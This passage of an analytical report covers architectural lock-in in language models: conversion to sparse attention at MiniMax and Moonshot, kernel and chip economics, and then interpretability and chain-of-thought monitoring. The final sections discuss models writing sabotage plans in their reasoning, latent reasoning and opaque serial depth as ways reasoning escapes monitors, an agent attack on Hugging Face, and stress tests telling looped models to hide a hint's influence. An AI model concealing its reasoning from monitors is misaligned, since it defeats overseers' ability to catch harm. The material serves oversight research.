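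Sun's explanation is that some attention heads specialize early in pre-training, and that further training could hardly change them afterward. Retrieval heads find a relevant passage far back in the text, and induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what came next. Keeping full attention in the heads that need it would help, but Sun thought it nearly impossible to identify all of them by hand. The automated selection described above may partly solve this, although it selects whole layers rather than individual heads.

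The sliding window itself may also explain the failure, even if the weights aren't rigid. It hides distant tokens completely, so a retrieval head restricted to it can't retrieve them however long it trains, and some other head would have to learn to do so. If this is the cause, converting a model to a mixer that can still reach distant text should be much easier.

MiniMax's next attempt fits this prediction. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu et al., 2026), which Sun co-authored, converted a model with 109 billion parameters to sparse attention. Each layer kept its queries, keys and values and gained a small index, made of two extra matrices, that scores earlier text in blocks of 128 tokens. Each group of heads then attends only to the 16 blocks it selects, at most 2,048 tokens, which can be anywhere in the earlier text. The selection always includes the block containing the current token.

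The team started from a full-attention model that had trained on 2.6 trillion tokens. For the next 40 billion, the model kept full attention while the index learned to predict where that attention went. The team then switched to the selected blocks and trained for another 360 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained a full-attention model and a model that was sparse almost from the start, each on the same total of 3 trillion tokens. Some of the results were:

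| Test | Full attention | Sparse from early on | Converted to sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval, programming | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 66.0 | 65.5 | 67.7 |
| RULER, retrieval from 8,000 tokens | 79.8 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
| RULER, retrieval from 32,000 tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

Across the 30 tests of this kind that Lai and colleagues report, the converted model scored higher than the full-attention model on 14, lower on 15 and the same on one. After a further 140 billion tokens of training on long texts, it matched full attention on long-range retrieval, scoring 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens against 72.0. At a million tokens, the sparse design processed prompts 14.2 times as fast as full attention and generated text 7.6 times as fast.

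The model that was sparse from early on beat the converted one on 24 of the 30 tests. Many of the differences are small, and each design had only one full-scale run, but the pattern suggests that a model learns to use a block better if it trains with it throughout.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has since converted a model about 26 times as large. The original, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and 93 layers, made up of 69 recurrent layers that use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 layers that use full softmax attention (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3* model card). Its successor, K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on 4 November 2026, keeps the 69 recurrent layers. The other 24 now use a sparse attention developed by another Chinese company, DeepSeek, in which an index picks up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each position (Raschka, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*). Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*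 describes K3.1 Pro as post-trained from K3, so Moonshot made the change without repeating pre-training. The gallery also includes a September 2026 derivative of the model MiMo-V2.5 in which sparse attention replaces full attention in all nine layers that used it.

The new layers save computation but not memory, because the model may need any earlier token later, so it has to keep them all. The cache grew from 27 to 33 kilobytes per token. That 6-kilobyte increase is exactly the space needed to store an index key of 128 two-byte numbers in each of 24 layers.

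K3.1 Pro scored 61.2 per cent on Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, compared with 55.95 per cent for K3, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot also used far more computing power for post-training this time, so the improvement cannot be attributed to sparse attention. news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported at the October launch that nobody had independently verified the company's results. The scores do suggest that any damage from the conversion was small enough for post-training to outweigh.

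Sparse attention applies softmax attention to fewer tokens, so MiniMax and Moonshot changed how their models use softmax attention without replacing it. Of the conversions described here, only Brumby's removed softmax attention from every layer, and Brumby also had the largest reported losses.

### The effect on switching costs

MiniMax's token counts allow an estimate of what conversion adds to the switching cost K. For a developer whose model is otherwise finished, a fair estimate is the 400 billion tokens of training after the change, which is 15 per cent of the 2.6 trillion before it. Conversion adds much less if the developer planned to train on those tokens anyway. The addition is then mainly the 40 billion tokens used to prepare the index, or 1.5 per cent of the original training, along with any loss of quality.

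Suppose the original training cost $100 million and the developer expects to spend another $100 million on running the model for users. At the higher estimate, conversion costs $15 million and pays for itself if the new block makes running the model more than about 1.18 times as efficient. Training a replacement from scratch for another $100 million could never pay for itself through savings on running costs alone, because those savings would always be smaller than that. Conversion can therefore make a switch worthwhile midway through a model's life, when the reuse argument should be strongest.

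Conversion saves more training compute when the new block closely resembles attention. Gated DeltaNet, power retention and sparse attention all use queries, keys and values, so a converted model can reuse the old matrices. With a block built on some other principle, it might reuse only the feed-forward layers, or nothing. Conversion could therefore steer the field toward close relatives of softmax attention and away from more radical designs, which would take relatively more compute to adopt.

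Trying a new mixer in a large model also takes less compute with conversion, which reduces the tuning gap. But the results are hard to interpret. A converted model may do well because of what the teacher had already learned, or badly because its weights developed around another mixer, so conversion cannot replace comparing the two designs when both are trained from scratch.

Every layer converted in these experiments started out as softmax attention. Manifest AI's conversion cost only $4,000 because the Qwen team had already trained a transformer on 36 trillion tokens. Developers might continue to pre-train with softmax attention, which they know how to do, and convert the model before release. Softmax attention would then persist in pre-training even if released models no longer used it. In MiniMax's experiments, however, the model that trained with sparse attention from early on usually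 did better than the one that switched late, which gives developers a reason to switch earlier.

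## Engineering reports: chips, software and know-how

Conversion lets a developer keep most of a model's weights, but the converted model still has to run fast on the developer's chips. A new block may need new kernels, new serving software and engineers who know how it fails. Controlled experiments rarely measure how much work this takes. Better evidence comes from companies that tried another block in a commercial model and explained what went wrong.

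### The hardware lottery

In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her best-known example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the methods by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were poor at doing many multiplications at once. Deep networks won wide acceptance more than twenty years later, with the help of graphics chips developed for video games.

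Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, two engineers at Google DeepMind, illustrate the difference on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects. In 2012, Google's DistBelief software trained networks on tens of thousands of ordinary processor cores, while the image network AlexNet needed only two graphics chips.

The same mechanism could now protect the transformer. Chips with large matrix-multiplication units run some blocks at close to full speed and others, such as the LSTM on Google's first TPU, at a few per cent of full speed. A researcher with a fixed budget can run more experiments on the fast blocks, so those blocks get better settings and code. Developers then use the fast blocks in products, and chip makers design the next chips around those products' workloads. A new chip takes two or three years to develop and has to sell for several more, so its designers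 choose operations that they expect to last.

Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg call this loop "virtuous if you buy into the current paradigm". They also present the case that the paradigm won on merit. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that the methods that gain most from more computing power win in the end, and deep networks have gained a great deal. If everyone uses similar chips, everyone also benefits from each improvement.

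In *The Giant Hippocampus*, the independent researcher Seol (2026) goes much further, arguing that the economics of graphics chips made the transformer "the path of least resistance rather than the principled choice". But Gundlach and colleagues measured the transformer's lead over the LSTM in operations, not in time, so faster chips could not have produced it directly. Seol has a better case for designs that nobody has tested at scale. Capsule networks, an image design from the late 2010s, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips, and nobody knows how good they would be after years of tuning.

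The recurrent mixers that compete with softmax attention today suit existing chips better than capsule networks do, because their designers have rewritten most of the computation as matrix multiplication. The hardware lottery therefore protects matrix multiplication much more than it protects softmax attention. The main disadvantage of a mixer like Gated DeltaNet is that less work has gone into its software.

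### How kernels add to the incumbent's lead

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, is a well-known example of software that makes a block faster without changing what it computes. The obvious way to compute softmax attention is to write every score to the chip's main memory, read the scores back to apply the softmax, and then read the resulting weights to average the values. For a text of 32,768 tokens, each attention head has about 1.07 billion scores. At two bytes each, they take up 2 GiB, and moving them can take longer than doing the multiplications.

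FlashAttention instead loads keys and values in blocks small enough for the chip's fast internal memory, and never stores the full table of scores. The difficulty is that softmax divides every weight by a sum over the whole text, which the kernel doesn't know until it reaches the last block. It gets around this by keeping two results for the text so far: the sum Z of the exponentials of the scores, and the weighted average o of the values. Two blocks then combine as

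$$Z = Z_1 + Z_2, \qquad o = \frac{Z_1 o_1 + Z_2 o_2}{Z_1 + Z_2}$$

Suppose the exponentials for four tokens are 1, 3, 2 and 4, and their values are 10, 20, 30 and 40. The first two tokens give Z = 4 and an average of 17.5, and the last two give Z = 6 and an average of 36.67. Combining them gives (70 + 220)/10 = 29, exactly what the softmax formula gives for all four at once. (The real kernel also subtracts the largest score before taking exponentials, to keep the numbers small.)

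Work of this kind raises the standard that a challenger has to meet. If g is a challenger's advantage in operations and u is the share of the chip's top speed that each block's kernels reach, its advantage in time is

$$g_{\text{time}} = g \times \frac{u_{\text{challenger}}}{u_{\text{incumbent}}}$$

A challenger with g = 1.5 whose kernels reach 20 per cent of top speed, against the incumbent's 50 per cent, has an advantage in time of 0.6. This means it takes about 1.7 times as long as the incumbent. Kernels that reached 40 per cent would raise this advantage to 1.2, and the challenger would be faster without any change to its design.

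*Inference Time Context Sparsity* (2026) measured this effect on an NVIDIA H100 chip, with texts of 128,000 tokens. It compared a sparse method with FlashInfer, a library of tuned kernels for full attention. In a model where every attention head has its own keys and values, the sparse method matched FlashInfer's speed when it read half of the tokens. Where several heads shared them, as in many current models, it matched FlashInfer only when it read about a tenth. Reading a hundredth of the tokens made it only 2.81 times as fast as FlashInfer. Nobody had tuned the step that selects the tokens, so more work may increase the speedup.

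MiniMax's engineers did that work for their own sparse attention. Lai and colleagues wrote a kernel for choosing the 16 highest-scoring blocks of text. It chose exactly the same blocks as the standard routine in PyTorch, the most widely used software for neural networks, and ran up to 5.1 times as fast. The engineers also made the chip process prompts by taking each block in turn and handling all the tokens that need it, instead of taking each token in turn and fetching the blocks it needs. This raises the number of operations the chip performs for every byte it moves from about 16 to about 85.

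The new kernel can reuse the basic structure of FlashAttention because sparse attention still computes a softmax. A recurrent mixer has no softmax, so it gains much less from that work. Past work on kernels therefore helps architectures similar to the incumbent more than dissimilar ones, as do reusable weights when a model is converted from one architecture to another.

Immature software also takes up engineers' time. Scholak (2025) reports in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that when his team added linear attention to its training software, the kernel libraries failed to build, with cryptic errors. He spent an afternoon looking for versions of PyTorch, NVIDIA's programming tools and the kernels that worked together without crashing. The software for serving the finished model lacked several standard features.

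Kernels are a weaker barrier when developers share them. Scholak reports that the volunteers behind Flash Linear Attention, an open-source library, added Moonshot's kernel for Kimi Delta Attention within hours of its release. Other developers could then try this mixer without writing their own kernel. The barrier would shrink further if AI agents became good at writing kernels.

### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

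MiniMax is one of the few companies that have publicly explained why they gave up a recurrent mixer. Its M1 model of June 2025 had seven layers of Lightning Attention for every layer of softmax attention, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026). Lightning Attention is a form of linear attention, which drops the softmax so that a layer can add each token to a fixed-size state. MiniMax-Text-01 had used the same mix that January. But M2, a 229.9-billion-parameter model released in October 2025, used softmax attention over the full text in all 62 layers.

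Sun gave the reasons in his post on the decision, and the company's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), repeated them the following May. The first reason was quality. When the team developed MiniMax-Text-01, its hybrids matched full attention on the usual tests, including MMLU and a test of long documents. At a larger scale, the hybrid had "clear deficits" in multi-hop reasoning, which means combining several facts to reach an answer, such as finding the birthplace of a particular film's director. The team devised new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but Sun did not know whether the result would hold in an even larger model.

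Sun's next reason was the amount of testing needed to compare models. Small differences between models are hard to distinguish from luck. If two models each solve about half the problems in a test, a developer needs roughly 5,000 independent problems before a gap of 2 percentage points exceeds two standard errors. SWE-bench Verified, a programming test that MiniMax used for M2, has only 500 problems, and an AI agent may need dozens of steps for each. He added that blocks respond differently to the training data, so repeating last month's experiment on today's data might reverse the result.

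Numerical precision caused trouble too. Developers store numbers with few digits to save memory and time. A KV cache tolerates this fairly well because the model writes each entry once and never changes it, whereas a recurrent layer updates the same numbers at every token and can accumulate rounding errors. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 256 is 258, so a running total that grows by 1 at a time gets stuck at 256. Sun says his colleagues ran into serious precision problems during M1's reinforcement learning, and that they should have found them earlier.

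The remaining reasons concern the software that serves users. Many requests begin with text that the server has already processed, such as the earlier turns of a conversation. Prefix caching stores the results for that text and reuses them. In a conversation of 20 turns with 1,000 tokens each, it reduces the total number of tokens processed from 210,000 to 20,000. A KV cache makes this easy, because the entries for the first 5,000 tokens are the same whatever comes next. A recurrent state mixes all the tokens together, so the server can resume from token 5,000 only if it saved a copy of the state at that point.

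Speculative decoding raises a similar problem. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than generating them one by one. When some tokens are wrong, a server with a KV cache can delete their entries. But a recurrent layer has already mixed the wrong tokens into its state, so the server needs a saved copy of the earlier state.

According to Sun, linear attention should in theory start to need less compute than full attention at a few thousand tokens, which is short by current standards. These problems kept MiniMax from achieving this saving in practice, but he thought all the serving problems "seem solvable".

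### Merit and immaturity

Lock-in depends on which of these reasons would remain if linear attention had received as much work as softmax attention. The weakness on multi-hop questions is the most likely to remain, because answering them requires a model to retrieve several exact details, which is harder with a fixed-size state. However, neither Sun's post nor the technical report's discussion of attention gives any scores for this weakness.

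The scores in the technical report come from a different experiment, in which MiniMax tried to convert its model to sliding-window attention. The original and converted models both scored 99 on two retrieval tests with 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the converted model scored 72 on one test and 93 on the other, while the original scored 90 and 99. After further training to follow instructions, the converted model did worse on most programming tasks but better on some other tests. These results provide little evidence about linear attention, which can carry information from any distance, though imperfectly.

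Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, regards the serving problems as limits of current implementations rather than of efficient attention in general. That fits prefix caching and speculative decoding, which need only a good way to store and restore copies of a state. It only partly fits precision, because the errors come from recurrence itself, and storing the state with more digits takes more memory.

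| Reason for full attention in M2 | Merit or immaturity | How M3 dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak multi-hop reasoning at scale | Probably merit, but without published scores | Kept softmax attention |
| Cost of evaluation | Immaturity of testing methods, for any new block | Compared designs with 109 billion parameters |
| Numerical precision | Some of both | Avoided a recurrent state |
| Prefix caching | Immaturity | Kept an ordinary KV cache |
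| Speculative decoding | Immaturity | Needed new kernels |

### M3 and sparse attention

MiniMax released its next model, M3, with sparse attention in June 2026. Lai and colleagues write that they chose sparse softmax attention "to maximally reuse existing software and hardware infrastructure". This is direct evidence that past investment influenced the design of a commercial model. It doesn't show that MiniMax gave up a better design to preserve that investment, because the company also had doubts about the quality of linear attention.

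How much computation the design saves depends on the length of the text. For a text of N tokens, Lai and colleagues give the number of operations in one attention layer as

$$F_{\text{full}} = 2H_q d_h N^2, \qquad F_{\text{sparse}} = H_{kv}\, d_{\text{idx}} N^2 + 4 H_q d_h N k B$$

Their test model has $H_q$ = 64 query heads that share $H_{kv}$ = 4 sets of keys and values, and each key has $d_h$ = 128 numbers. It selects k = 16 blocks of B = 128 tokens. The first term of $F_{\text{sparse}}$ is the index, which compares every token with all earlier ones, though much more cheaply than full attention does. The second term is the attention over the selected blocks. With index vectors of 128 numbers, the formulas give:

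| Length of text | Full attention's operations divided by sparse attention's |
|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.97 |
| 32,768 tokens | 6.4 |
| 1,048,576 tokens | 28.4 |

Sparse attention therefore saves nothing on short texts. On the longest texts, the index accounts for eight-ninths of the remaining operations, so further gains would have to come mainly from an index that needs fewer operations.

The measured speed-ups are smaller than the reduction in operations, because selecting blocks and fetching scattered data also take time. SemiAnalysis' *minimax m3* quotes two sets of figures. In the test model, at a million tokens, prompts were processed 14.2 times faster and generation was 7.6 times faster. The M3 model card from MiniMax gives speed-ups of 9 times for prompts and 15 times for generation, with a twentieth of the computation per token, but it compares M3 with M2. M2 stores twice as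 many sets of keys and values in each layer as the test model does, which slows generation and may explain why the model card's generation speed-up is about twice as high. M2 also has a context window of only 192,000 tokens, so a comparison at a million tokens goes far beyond the length it was designed to handle.

Keeping an ordinary KV cache made M3 easier to serve. vLLM, an open-source project for serving software, supported the model on the day of its release, with prefix caching and speculative decoding, on both NVIDIA and AMD chips. Its developers left the cache-management code largely unchanged, but vLLM needed new kernels to score blocks, select them and attend to them, with separate versions for reading prompts and generating text. The developers also had to rework the generation kernels for speculative decoding, which can give each request more than one new token at a time. This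 was more work than *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) had predicted. That article, written before the release and based on a diagram that MiniMax had published, said existing kernels would need little or no modification.

MiniMax moved from a linear hybrid to full attention and then to sparse attention within a year, so it isn't tightly bound to any one mixer. But both changes led to some form of softmax attention, and the company has not gone back to a recurrent mixer.

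### Scholak's reading of the episode

Scholak argued that MiniMax's return to full attention strengthened the case for hybrids, although many people took it as proof that efficient attention had failed. His team builds hybrids, so he had an interest in that conclusion, but he also thought MiniMax had made the right choice for a model of M2's size at the time.

Scholak's argument starts from the fact that M2 reasons in writing before it answers and does worse if its earlier reasoning is removed from the conversation. The text therefore keeps growing, and full attention takes more computation with every turn. Delethink can limit the computation for a single long chain of reasoning by having the model work in pieces of 8,000 tokens and carry only the end of each piece into the next. It doesn't solve M2's problem, because the reasoning from earlier turns has to stay in the conversation. Scholak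 concluded that hybrids would eventually become essential for this kind of work.

NVIDIA's Jet-Nemotron addresses Sun's difficulty in identifying which attention heads to keep by using an automated search to decide which layers should have full attention. For a 36-layer model, the search selected 3 layers with full attention, 7 with sliding windows and 26 with linear attention, out of about 30.5 billion possible arrangements. This 4-billion-parameter model generated text 21 times as fast as Qwen3-1.7B at 64,000 tokens and had better test scores. The scores are less impressive than the speed because Qwen3-1.7B has less than half as many parameters.

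Scholak writes that MiniMax's model got worse when the company converted it to a Lightning Attention hybrid, but Sun's post and the technical report both say the conversion used sliding windows. The correction helps Scholak's case, because it means the conversion was not a failed test of linear attention at M2's scale.

At the time, nobody had published results for a hybrid as large as M2, and Scholak accepted that full attention was the safer choice until somebody did. Moonshot has since done so with Kimi K3, which has about 12 times as many parameters as M2 and uses recurrent mixers in roughly three-quarters of its layers. K3 shows that a developer can overcome the engineering problems at that scale, though it doesn't prove that a hybrid would have suited MiniMax. M3 supports another part of Scholak's argument, that full attention requires too much computation for long texts. MiniMax evidently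 agreed, but the replacement it found, which needs less computation, was not a recurrent hybrid.

### What other developers may have found

Sun's account gives a realistic picture of the problems of switching architectures, including some that no controlled experiment would reveal, such as the missing support for prefix caching. It cannot show how common they are. Companies that switch without trouble have less reason to write about it, and those that give up early may never mention the attempt. Sun was also explaining a decision that users had criticised, which gave him a reason to stress the difficulties.

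Other developers may have reached different conclusions from similar experiments. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss uses sliding windows, the design that MiniMax had tried and rejected, and Sun writes that the model's structure surprised his team. He learned of it only because OpenAI released the weights. Companies that keep their models closed usually keep the architecture secret too, as Moonshot did with its earlier model Kimi k1.5. Public reports therefore do not show whether the largest closed laboratories have tested recurrent mixers at full scale, or what they found.

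### Chips designed for transformers

MiniMax could change its mixer twice because general-purpose graphics chips ran all three versions. Chips built specifically for transformers could make such a change more expensive. The best-known company in this field is Etched, an American start-up whose chip, Sohu, is designed only for inference.

According to Hardwareluxx's *Etched und der spezialisierte KI-Chip*, Sohu's circuits fix the main patterns of a transformer's computation: its matrix multiplications, the path data takes through the chip, and how the chip reads memory. The chip omits much of the circuitry that makes a graphics chip flexible, which should save energy. A compiler translates each model into instructions for the fixed units.

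In June 2026, Etched (2026) announced that its systems were running DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and Mamba models, so the hardware cannot have the weights or layer sizes of any one of them built in. Mamba is the most informative case because it is a recurrent design. Either its matrix multiplications fit Sohu's fixed units, or the chip is more general than it is usually described. However, the announcement gives no speeds, so it does not show how well the chip runs any of these models.

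The slower such a chip runs other blocks, the more strongly it would tie its owner to softmax attention. In the earlier example, a challenger that needed different hardware had to be more than five times as efficient to justify scrapping working chips. That threshold does not apply if Sohu runs recurrent models at a good speed, but if it runs them at a tenth of the speed of transformers, its owner has a strong reason to keep using transformers until the chips wear out.

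Etched was growing quickly in the second half of 2026, but from a small base. In June it announced a working chip, $800 million raised and more than $1 billion in signed contracts. The contracts equal about 0.14 per cent of the $725 billion that four large companies planned to spend on capital goods in 2026. *Etched lands SK Hynix investment after betting on custom AI inference chips* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the company's value at $10.3 billion at the start of August. Later that month, Etched raised another $700 million at a valuation of $21 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*).

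Etched has also delivered its first systems, which a trading company uses for real work in its data centre, according to *Стартап Etched за 26 дней удвоил оценку до $21 млрд* (Darth Sahara, 2026). Several trading firms are among Etched's investors, so the order may not be an independent judgement of the chip. Etched's $21 billion valuation reflects what investors expect, and far too few of its chips are in use today to hold back a move to different building blocks.

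The Dutch company EUCLYD advertises a programmable inference chip on the grounds that AI models change quickly, according to IO+'s *EUCLYD takes aim at Nvidia with 100x more efficient AI chip* (2026). The company claims the chip matches the efficiency of fixed designs, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and full production is planned only for 2028. If the claim is right, buyers will not have to choose between efficiency and the freedom to change neural-network building blocks.

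Specialised hardware can also favour alternatives to softmax attention. In October 2026, BrainChip (2026) announced a processor design for state-space models with up to 3 billion parameters. Its customers would build it into battery-powered devices such as earbuds, where a KV cache that grows with every word is a serious problem. Recurrent mixers such as state-space models could become standard in small devices while softmax attention remains standard in data centres.

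### NVIDIA's investment in hybrids

NVIDIA sells many of the chips on which transformers run, yet it has supported alternatives to transformers for years. It would have little obvious reason to do so if the hardware lottery strongly protected the transformer. Its researchers carried out the 2024 comparison of Mamba with transformers at 8 billion parameters, and it has since released the hybrid Nemotron-H and published Jet-Nemotron. *HydraHead* (2026) cites a more recent model, Nemotron 3 Super, as a hybrid of Mamba and transformer layers intended for AI agents.

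This investment reduces the tuning gap, and NVIDIA can recover the cost by selling chips to every developer that adopts the new block. NVIDIA's role is much like that of the landowner in Liebowitz and Margolis's example.

NVIDIA's interests still limit which alternatives it is likely to support. Mamba-2 and its successors rely on matrix multiplication, so they run on the chips NVIDIA already makes. A block that ran best on completely different hardware would threaten NVIDIA's business, and its inventors would probably have to find another sponsor. NVIDIA also doesn't need to choose between hybrids and sparse attention, because both run on its chips. One of its employees worked with Lai and colleagues on MiniMax's sparse attention.

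## Interpretability and oversight as reasons to keep a block

A new block may run well on existing chips and still be harder to check for dangerous behaviour. Leventov expects developers to have invested heavily in interpretability and monitoring before the first AGI, and this could tie them to a block more tightly than kernels do. Slow code costs money, but a developer whose safety methods stop working may be unable to tell whether a model is fit to release. Some of these methods analyse the numbers inside a model, and others its written reasoning.

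### Methods that need attention weights

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithms a network has learned. Much of this research on language models has centred on attention heads. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) recounts a 2019 study of BERT that found heads linking verbs to their direct objects and nouns to their determiners with over 75 per cent accuracy. Researchers could see these links in the attention weights. A recurrent mixer has no such weights. It passes information on implicitly through its state, which *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) gives as one reason these models are harder to interpret.

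Attention weights can mislead, so losing them matters less than it might seem. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) cites evidence that they do not always match what drives a model's output.

Several other methods need only activations, the vectors that pass from block to block. A probe is a small classifier that tests whether an activation x contains some piece of information, such as whether a statement is true. A sparse autoencoder rewrites x as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary:

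$$x \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad \text{with most } f_i = 0$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction that ideally stands for one concept, and $f_i$ measures how strongly that concept is present. Steering changes the model's behaviour by adding a vector to x. Researchers find that vector by taking the average activation over examples with the behaviour and subtracting the average over examples without it. If the average is (3, 1) with the behaviour and (1, 1) without it, the steering vector is (2, 0).

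The residual connection helps these methods carry over, because researchers can probe or steer the running vector whichever kind of mixer adds to it.

### Tests on recurrent models

Paulo and colleagues (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, reproduced three findings about transformers in two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV, using methods that work on activations. Steering vectors can control a model. A simple linear map can turn the activations of middle layers into readable predictions of the next token, which get better with depth. Probes can recover the correct answer from a model trained to give a wrong one.

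*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to compare Mamba with transformers and found that most of their features were similar. Mamba's circuits for induction, the copying of repeated patterns, also had a similar structure. One difference was that Mamba writes information about a token into its state at the next position, so a researcher who looked only at the token's own position could miss it.

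Two later comparisons disagree. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj (2026) matched features from Mamba-130m and the transformer Pythia-70m over 10 million tokens, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of cases two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. He found no systematic divergence, and 99.98 per cent of Mamba's features scored near the top of the range. But *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that only 5 per cent of features could transfer between the architectures, with a similarity of 0.78 for their activations but only 0.23 for their functions.

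The two results may be compatible, because features can respond to the same words but affect the output differently. Nagaraj's models are also tiny, and almost every feature scores at the same end of the scale, so the score can hardly distinguish good matches from poor ones.

Even the 5 per cent figure is weak evidence about switching costs. Two transformers trained separately also arrange their activations differently, so researchers normally train new probes and autoencoders for each model. A change of block adds to K, the switching cost, only if the methods themselves need more work. Conversion might reduce even this routine retraining, since each new mixer is first trained to imitate the attention layer it replaces. Old probes could then still be roughly accurate, which would be easy to test.

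Most of the extra work concerns the recurrent state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists open problems such as how a state stores information and how to trace cause and effect through its updates. A probe on the activations detects only what the layer reads out at that position, but the state may also hold information that the model first uses thousands of tokens later. A KV cache can also hold information for later use, but each of its entries belongs to a known token.

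*Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) tests whether hybrid models retrieve facts from the context only through their attention layers. It disables layers, measures what the model can still find, and describes the retrieval mechanism as attention-based. If this holds for larger hybrids, researchers can keep using their existing tools to study exact recall, with fewer attention layers to examine.

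Interpretability researchers have moved from one building block to another before. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that circuit analysis began with convolutional networks. The review also describes how mixture-of-experts designs made transformers harder to analyze. In these models, each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward networks, called experts. Researchers often replace one activation with another to see its effect, but in these models the replacement may also change which experts later layers select, making the result harder to interpret. Moonshot used this design in its Kimi Linear experiments, and it is now common in large models. Developers evidently accepted this difficulty to lower computing costs.

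### Reasoning in readable text

The stronger argument for keeping an architecture comes from chain-of-thought monitoring. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, or intermediate steps, before they answer. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads this text for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, report that models planning to cheat or sabotage a task often write the plan in their chain of thought. Their position paper has more than 40 authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

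Monitoring a model's written reasoning can work for two reasons. The first is that a model may tend to write down its reasoning even when it doesn't have to, though training could remove this habit. The second depends on the architecture. When a transformer processes a token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a written token. A task with enough consecutive steps therefore forces the model to write some of them down. People can usually understand what it writes because it first learned from human text.

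Monitoring may miss harmful reasoning that happens in the activations while the written steps look harmless, and some dangerous actions need little reasoning. But it has already been useful. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that, according to the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, reading chains of thought was one of the few ways to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

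Korbak and colleagues warn that new architectures could end this advantage. Some designs reason in a latent space, passing vectors back into the network without turning them into words. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) states that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, can rely on chain-of-thought monitoring only if the most advanced models continue to resemble today's language models and reason in text that a monitor can follow. The paper allows one alternative, a second model that translates latent reasoning into text.

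If this constraint kept the transformer in use, the transformer would persist mostly on merit, because even a developer with no existing tools to protect would have a reason to prefer a model whose reasoning people can read.

### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes the argument about layers quantitative by defining opaque serial depth, the longest chain of simple operations that a model can perform between one readable point and the next. Operations that can run at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because two pairs can be added at the same time before the final sum, and adding n numbers has a depth of about log₂ n.

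For L layers, T tokens, activations of D numbers and n steps of latent reasoning, the depth grows as follows:

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network with non-linear updates | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer with latent reasoning | nL(log T + log D) |

Brown-Cohen and two colleagues at Google DeepMind calculate that Google's Gemma 3 27B, a transformer, has a depth of at most 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. This limit is 11,662 at the model's maximum length of 131,072 tokens, and doubling the text adds only 20. A non-linear recurrent network allows a chain of at least 131,072 steps for a text of 131,072 tokens. The researchers therefore suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures.

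That advice fits the LSTM much better than Mamba or Gated DeltaNet, whose linear updates don't have to run one after another. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, concludes that such mixers increase depth only moderately, but it still describes Kimi K3 as somewhat concerning because of its recurrent layers. Quality and oversight conflict here, because a mixer that can track a hundred swaps in its state is better at following code but also less dependent on writing the swaps down.

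Looping has a simpler effect, because running the whole stack k times multiplies its depth by k. Redwood Research gives an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\left(4\lceil \log_2 D\rceil + \lceil \log_2 T\rceil + 17\right)$$

With 60 layers, activations of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives a depth of 60 × 82 = 4,920. Two loops give 9,840, the same as an ordinary model with 120 layers. Four loops give 19,680, which is more than the 17,000 that Redwood Research gives as the maximum for open models that reason in text. Latent reasoning could increase the depth much more, since 1,000 steps multiply it by 1,000.

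Depth is only a rough guide to hidden reasoning. About 12,200 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth comes from repeatedly normalising 16 numbers, a process that has no learned weights and could not carry out a plan. Redwood Research calls this a flaw in its definition of depth.

### Tests of looped models

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested whether looping makes monitoring harder in practice. In five of eight tasks, they gave the model the correct answer, presented as the user's guess, and in the other three they gave it a condition to take into account. In the stress tests, they told the model to hide the influence of this information and used another AI model to look for signs of that influence in the chain of thought.

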